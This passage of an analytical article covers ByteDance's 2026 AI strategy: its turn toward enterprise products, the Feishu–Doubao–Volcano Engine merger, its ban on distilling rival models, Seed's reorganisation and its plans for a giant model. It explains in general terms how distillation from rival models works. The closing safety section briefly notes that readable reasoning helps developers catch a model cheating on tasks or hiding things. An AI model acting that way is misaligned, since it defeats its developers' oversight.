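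Businesses looked like better customers than consumers. According to LatePost, senior ByteDance people visited Anthropic in about April, when its coding agent had already found a large paying market. Soon afterwards ByteDance began to move AI resources from consumer products like Doubao towards enterprise ones, and its top leaders set a goal of increasing MaaS revenue tenfold. Liang had named the assistant as the peak only a few months earlier. He had also talked about business customers in January, but they were now getting more of the company's attention.

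### New principles and a merger

On 29 June, Liang sent all employees a letter revising ByteDance's ten leadership principles, his first such letter in four years. Under the new version, managers are expected to set ambitious goals and spend time with the people who do the work and use the products. "Sense of crisis", the slogan of 2024, returned as part of a separate principle. Under another, "Context over Control", managers are expected to share information widely and rely less on approvals. Liang had also addressed this in his 2021 talk about rules.

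According to the DoNews column, the principles count in managers' promotions and annual appraisals. The column connects the letter with a run of senior departures and argues that AI is replacing managers who mostly pass information up and down. But the letter can't explain all of the departures, because several of those changes began before it, in businesses such as live streaming that had problems of their own. It may have made it easier to move managers.

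In the larger change, on 30 July, ByteDance merged the product teams of Feishu and Doubao under Doubao's head, Zhao Qi, and Feishu's head, Xie Xin, now reports to him, according to *字节跳动To B战略升级* (吕, 2026). Tan Dai leads a new organisation that combines Feishu's marketing, sales and customer-service staff with Volcano Engine's and sells both models and office software. 钛媒体's *字节调整飞书、火山、豆包组织架构，ToB业务走向一体化* (2026) called the reorganisation the biggest change to ByteDance's enterprise business since 2021 and gave the new organisation's name as the Creativity Service Platform.

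Agents are the main reason for the merger. If a manager asks for a summary of the week's sales, a chatbot can write one once the manager pastes in the numbers, but an agent has to find them in the company's files, check that the manager may see them, and perhaps book a meeting to discuss them. Feishu holds the documents, calendars and permissions, Volcano Engine supplies the computing power, and Doubao interprets the request. Three separate teams would each have had reason to build their own agent and sell it to the same customers.

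Alibaba had tried something similar in 2020, when it combined its cloud business with DingTalk, its office software. 钛媒体 reports that some people in the industry now consider the move premature. The two businesses could send each other customers, but neither product needed the other. ByteDance is betting that agents have changed this.

开柒 (2026), in *字节重大调整*, wrote that the merger had demoted Feishu, ByteDance's office software business, and broken it up. 开柒 guessed that Feishu's managers were unhappy, since they had previously run a business on a par with Doubao and Volcano Engine. ByteDance responded that Feishu would keep its existing products and services unchanged and work more closely with Doubao. Some Feishu customers were already testing an enterprise edition of Doubao that can use their documents, meetings and group chats.

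That should reassure customers, but it doesn't address the concern about Feishu's standing. Its product staff now work for the head of Doubao, and if improving Feishu conflicts with improving Doubao, Doubao will probably take priority. Given Liang's priorities, this looks intentional.

In August Liang said he hoped Doubao would support other ByteDance businesses as Douyin does. Douyin provides an audience for live streaming, online shopping and local services, and its advertising makes money while people watch. Doubao has the audience, but according to LatePost it generated only about 10 million yuan of shopping a day. 高 and 陈 suggest that most people enjoy browsing and don't want to hand it over to an assistant. Office work may suit Doubao better, because people are usually glad to finish it sooner and their employers already pay for software that helps.

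## Training its own models and accepting a lag, July to December 2026

Doubao and the new office products depend on ByteDance's language models, which fell further behind the best foreign models in the first half of 2026. At a meeting of the whole Seed division in July, Zhang Yiming ruled out distillation, a quick way to narrow the gap.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many problems, saves the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and discards those that fail a check. The developer then trains the student to predict each next token in the remaining text, as in pre-training, so the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

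Learning from a teacher is quick because the teacher has already found the solutions. Reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, rewards a model for its own successes, so the model has to succeed sometimes. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, there is less than a 1% chance that any of eight attempts succeeds. Otherwise all eight score 0, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing. A capable teacher supplies a complete solution immediately, and the student learns from every token of it.

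Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The argument at ByteDance was about using competitors' models.

### Zhang's instruction

Zhang held the July meeting with Wu Yonghui, Seed's head of research, according to 智东西's *曝字节训10亿参数大模型，或超Mythos 5，张一鸣、梁汝波先后发声* (2026). He argued that distillation only copies what another model can already do, so a company that relies on it can get close to its rival but will struggle to overtake it. He didn't want to take a shortcut, even if Seed temporarily fell behind its Chinese competitors.

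TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) cautions that this was not reported as a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises the most detailed account, an article by the journalist Luo Yihang for the Chinese outlet Guixinren. Luo's anonymous sources said Seed's researchers may distil ByteDance's own models but not a competitor's, whether closed or open-weight.

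They also traced the rule to 2023, when some engineers had used output from OpenAI's GPT in research on a small model. That April ByteDance began checking how staff used GPT, then barred GPT's output from its training data. Later it compared samples of its own models' answers with GPT's, partly to check whether the people it paid to write training examples had secretly used GPT. OpenAI still suspended ByteDance's account in December 2023. The use that The Verge reported may have predated the rule, or some engineers may have ignored it.

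Luo describes three later debates inside Seed. After R1 appeared in January 2025, some researchers proposed distillation, which meant adding answers from leading American models to Seed's training while keeping its own pre-training. About a year later, American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export rules kept from Chinese companies. Supporters of distillation argued that better data could make up for weaker chips, because Seed could see which approaches had worked elsewhere without paying to try them all.

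The third debate began after Moonshot AI, a much smaller Chinese company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model nearly as good as the leading American ones. This time researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise. ByteDance could run these on its own servers, with less legal risk and no need for disguised accounts, but Zhang rejected this proposal too.

His argument is right about distillation on its own, but a company can distil a rival's model first and then improve it with its own reinforcement learning. That is closer to what the researchers wanted and could in principle produce a better model than the teacher. A complete ban on distillation therefore has to be justified by its effect on the team that uses it, as ByteDance argued later in the year.

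Seed enforces the ban by checking for unusual use of outside models' APIs and filtering open-source data more strictly, according to Yicai's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026). These checks probably can't catch everything, because the web now contains a lot of text written by rival models.

### Liang's explanation

On 6 August Liang defended the policy at the company's mid-year all-hands. He said that Doubao remained competitive and the video model Seedance was still among the best in the world, but that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading overseas ones had widened. Caixin's *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (2026) gave the same account, citing people familiar with the meeting. Liang also admitted that Doubao's models were not outstanding at programming, comparing them with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

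Liang said ByteDance would keep developing its own language models, accept being behind for a while and focus on the long term. The previous day he had seen a report that outside pressure was the real reason, which he called a wild guess. He wanted the team to delay gratification and build a solid technical base, which he considered essential to reaching AGI, according to National Business Daily's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026).

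The report was most likely The Information's. It cited people close to the company who said one reason for the ban was ByteDance's history with the US government over TikTok. Distillation had become a political issue in Washington. Anthropic had accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of using large numbers of accounts to extract Claude's outputs, and White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's latest model to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had not accused ByteDance, which had good reason to avoid such an accusation.

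Luo's sources said TikTok carried "almost zero" weight in the decision. The history they describe supports Liang, because a rule from 2023 can't have been a response to accusations made in 2026. The ban on open-weight models is also broader than a company worried only about Washington would need. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, since distilling a model that American officials believe was distilled from Claude could have drawn ByteDance into the same dispute. The technical motive was probably the main one, though ByteDance benefits politically either way.

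Liang explained the policy to the company, but the decision seems to have been Zhang's. According to Luo, Zhang rejected the compromise and told Seed's staff himself, although he had rarely spoken at their meetings before. At the same meeting, he said the merger of Feishu, Volcano Engine and Doubao's resources was meant to gain an advantage in computing power and data, even though Liang runs those businesses. The Star's *ByteDance joins AI elite in race to perfect world models* (2026) also describes Zhang's close interest in a Seed model that would place users in a simulated three-dimensional world. Liang had his own reasons to support the ban, having put the upper limit of intelligence ahead of user numbers in February 2025.

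### How far behind

According to Luo, ByteDance's language models have had little visibility on international leaderboards, which makes the gap hard for outsiders to measure. In a November commentary, *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, 钛媒体 judged Seed clearly behind the Chinese start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu in programming and agents. If that is right, ByteDance trails companies that face the same export rules and have much less money.

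Size gives a rough comparison. These were the reported parameter counts in August 2026, when ByteDance's plan for a much larger model became known:

| Model | Company | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 8 trillion (industry estimate) |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | about 5 trillion (industry estimate) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion |
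| V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion |
| Seed's planned model | ByteDance | over 5 trillion, or up to 10 trillion |

LatePost described discussions about a ByteDance model with more than 5 trillion parameters, and the next day the Financial Times reported that the company was already pre-training one with up to 10 trillion. 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) relays both figures, along with warnings that the final size was undecided and that ByteDance might never release the model.

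智东西 reported that Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max trailed Fable 5 only in some areas, although they are about half its estimated size. ByteDance may therefore need more than a bigger model to catch up.

### Zhu's case against distillation

Zhu Wenjia gave ByteDance's fullest explanation on 3 December, at a ceremony for student researchers who had won its scholarships. 王 notes that the company posted the text on Seed's official account. The students were potential recruits, who are more attracted to a company that promises original research than to one that copies, but Zhu's arguments were specific enough to test.

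Most importantly, distillation hides whether pre-training has improved. Suppose Seed pre-trains two models in different ways, and after ordinary post-training they would score 40 and 46 on some test. If the team also trains both on several trillion tokens of a rival's best answers, both might score about 70. Users get a better model either way, but the researchers can no longer see that the second method was better. After a few rounds of this, the team has a strong model but doesn't know how to build the next one.

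Seed could avoid this problem by testing its models before adding the distilled data, or by training a second version without it. Zhu said that Seed's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, had fallen fairly quickly in 2026, and a team can measure that before post-training starts. But a lower loss doesn't show exactly how useful the finished model will be, and training second versions takes scarce computing power. A team under pressure to release something would be tempted to skip these tests, so a complete ban makes some sense.

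Zhu's second argument is that distillation will become less useful. As rivals' models do less of their reasoning in readable text, there will be less of it to copy, and what remains may be strange. This could well happen, but it is a weak argument against distilling today's models. Rivals will also still have to show customers finished answers and working code, which a student model can learn from even without the reasoning.

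Third, he argued that ByteDance can't reach the upper limit of intelligence without scaling. Small models may do well on everyday tasks, he said, but they have a low ceiling on rare ones. This is a reason to build a large model, but a company could do that and still use distillation.

Zhu said that ByteDance wanted to concentrate its resources on Seed, so it had not invested in any other company that makes general-purpose models. ByteDance also tries to get more from the chips it has. MegaScale, a training system it built in 2023, used more than 55% of the chips' theoretical capacity for training, 1.3 times the rate of the leading open-source software at the time.

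### Finding enough data

Without more good data, a larger model's extra parameters add little. Zhu cited industry guesses that the frontier labs pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as much as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. He said a company might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens and throw away nine tenths to get 100 trillion usable ones.

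ByteDance's models were already processing 180 trillion tokens a day for users in June 2026, so 1,000 trillion tokens is less than six days of that traffic. Spread over six months, it would be about 5.6 trillion a day, or 3% of the June level. Generating it would take more than 3% of the computing power used for that traffic, because the daily total probably includes input text, which takes less computing power to process than output takes to generate.

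Quality is the bigger obstacle. Zhu said that the synthetic text must contain a lot of good reasoning, and a weaker model produces less of it. If only one token in 20 were usable, ByteDance would have to generate 2,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones. The companies with the best models can therefore make the best training data, which helps them stay ahead. Distillation would let ByteDance train on the output of those models. Without it, Seed has to improve its own models and its data together.

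ByteDance can also buy data. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that in August ByteDance created a companywide department called AI Data and Safety (AI数据与安全), at the same level as Seed and Douyin, to find and buy data and deliver evaluations. Huxiu says ByteDance turned to outside data partly because of the ban on distillation and the plan for a giant model. Years of clicks and viewing times from Douyin are excellent for recommending videos but contain little of the step-by-step work that an agent has to learn. Buying data also makes the ban harder to enforce, because a supplier may use a rival's model to produce what it sells. ByteDance had the same worry in 2023, when it checked for GPT's influence.

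Zhu also hopes to train larger models on the next generation of Chinese chips, which would reduce ByteDance's dependence on American export policy.

### Reorganising Seed

Seed's structure made a very large model harder to build. Seed had grown to about 1,000 people, and when Wu Yonghui interviewed more than 100 of its core researchers after joining, he found that its groups didn't work together well. In October 2025, Zhu began reporting to Wu instead of sharing the leadership with him, according to 雷峰网's *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*.

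The technical problems were just as serious. In the second half of 2025, training of the next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months changing its design and data before they could finish it. Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, recalled that the team had sometimes debated and tested an idea for months before returning to the original proposal. Such delays could use up the time ByteDance needs for independent research.

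In August 2026 Seed created four departments: Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat (TechNode, *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*, 2026). Pretrain Data combines teams that had worked separately on text, code, images and speech data, and Horizon RL brings together some of the reinforcement-learning researchers. Qin Yujia leads post-training for office work and agents, and Zhu leads it for chat.

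钛媒体 gives two reasons for the change. ByteDance no longer had enough computing power to support many competing projects. It also wanted its next model to handle text, images and sound together, which requires one team to decide how much of each goes into training. ByteDance had traditionally let several teams compete and backed the winner, but a giant model is too expensive to train several times.

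The commentary also treats the reshuffle as a victory for Zeng Yan, a Seedance leader who believes strongly in scaling, over Zhou Chang, a senior researcher from Alibaba whose department lost its independence. But both the commentary and 雷峰网 say Zhou supported Zeng's proposal in late 2025 for a video model of at least 200 billion parameters, when colleagues thought 100 billion safer. The commentary reports that Zhou has left, but 雷峰网 found conflicting accounts of the departure and no clear link to the reorganisation.

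According to LatePost, Xiang Liang, the head of Seed's foundation team, is leading the giant model and working with Shen Ke, who is responsible for its language data. Other reports say Zhang is leading it personally. Zhang may well be closely involved, but Xiang is more likely to be running the project day to day.

### When ByteDance might catch up

In the autumn, Zhang told AI staff that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up with the frontier until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to The Paper's *张一鸣谈字节AI：最早2029年追平OpenAI* (2026). He considered the small size of Seed's pre-training dataset the most urgent problem.

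This makes the "temporary" lag at least three years long. By the smartphone timetable that Liang cited in January, the contest over AI assistants will have ended well before the lag does. Zhang must expect either that the contest will last longer or that Doubao can keep its users with a model that is good but not the best. Doubao's popularity in China somewhat supports the second possibility, though businesses that buy coding agents have more reason to switch to a better model.

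Zhu acknowledged that ByteDance was not certain it could reach the front, and that if it fell behind it might be in a very weak position or face serious consequences. The researchers who wanted to distil had made a similar point. A weaker model attracts fewer of the professional users whose work would help improve it, so accepting a lag in order to learn could also slow ByteDance's learning.

### Safety

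In the text that 凤凰网科技 printed, Zhu compared the possible effect of AI to the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. He hoped that AGI would cure diseases, discover materials and reveal new laws of physics. He warned of the danger to ByteDance if it failed to keep up. He did not discuss how to keep such a system under human control or prevent its misuse, and neither subject appears in the National Business Daily and Yicai accounts of Liang's August speech. A talk to scholarship winners and two short news reports are too little to establish what Zhu or Liang thinks about AI risk.

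ByteDance does have people working on related problems. Its research on responsible AI moved from its older AI laboratory into Seed around the time Wu arrived in 2025. The 安全 in the name of the new AI Data and Safety department can mean either safety or security, and the duties Huxiu describes mostly concern data. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok. That experience is useful for deciding what a chatbot may tell children, but less useful for testing whether a model can deceive its developers.

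Zhu's prediction that readable reasoning will decline also matters for safety, because such reasoning gives developers a chance to notice when a model is cheating on a task or hiding something. Seed's work on Ouro and Recycler moves away from readable reasoning too. If ByteDance builds its main models this way, it will need other methods of checking them.

The giant model would make those checks more important. By August, Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations over safety concerns. 智东西 treated the American labs' safety troubles as an opening for Chinese competitors. If ByteDance's model is as capable as Mythos 5, the company will have to decide whether to offer it to all Doubao and Volcano Engine users.
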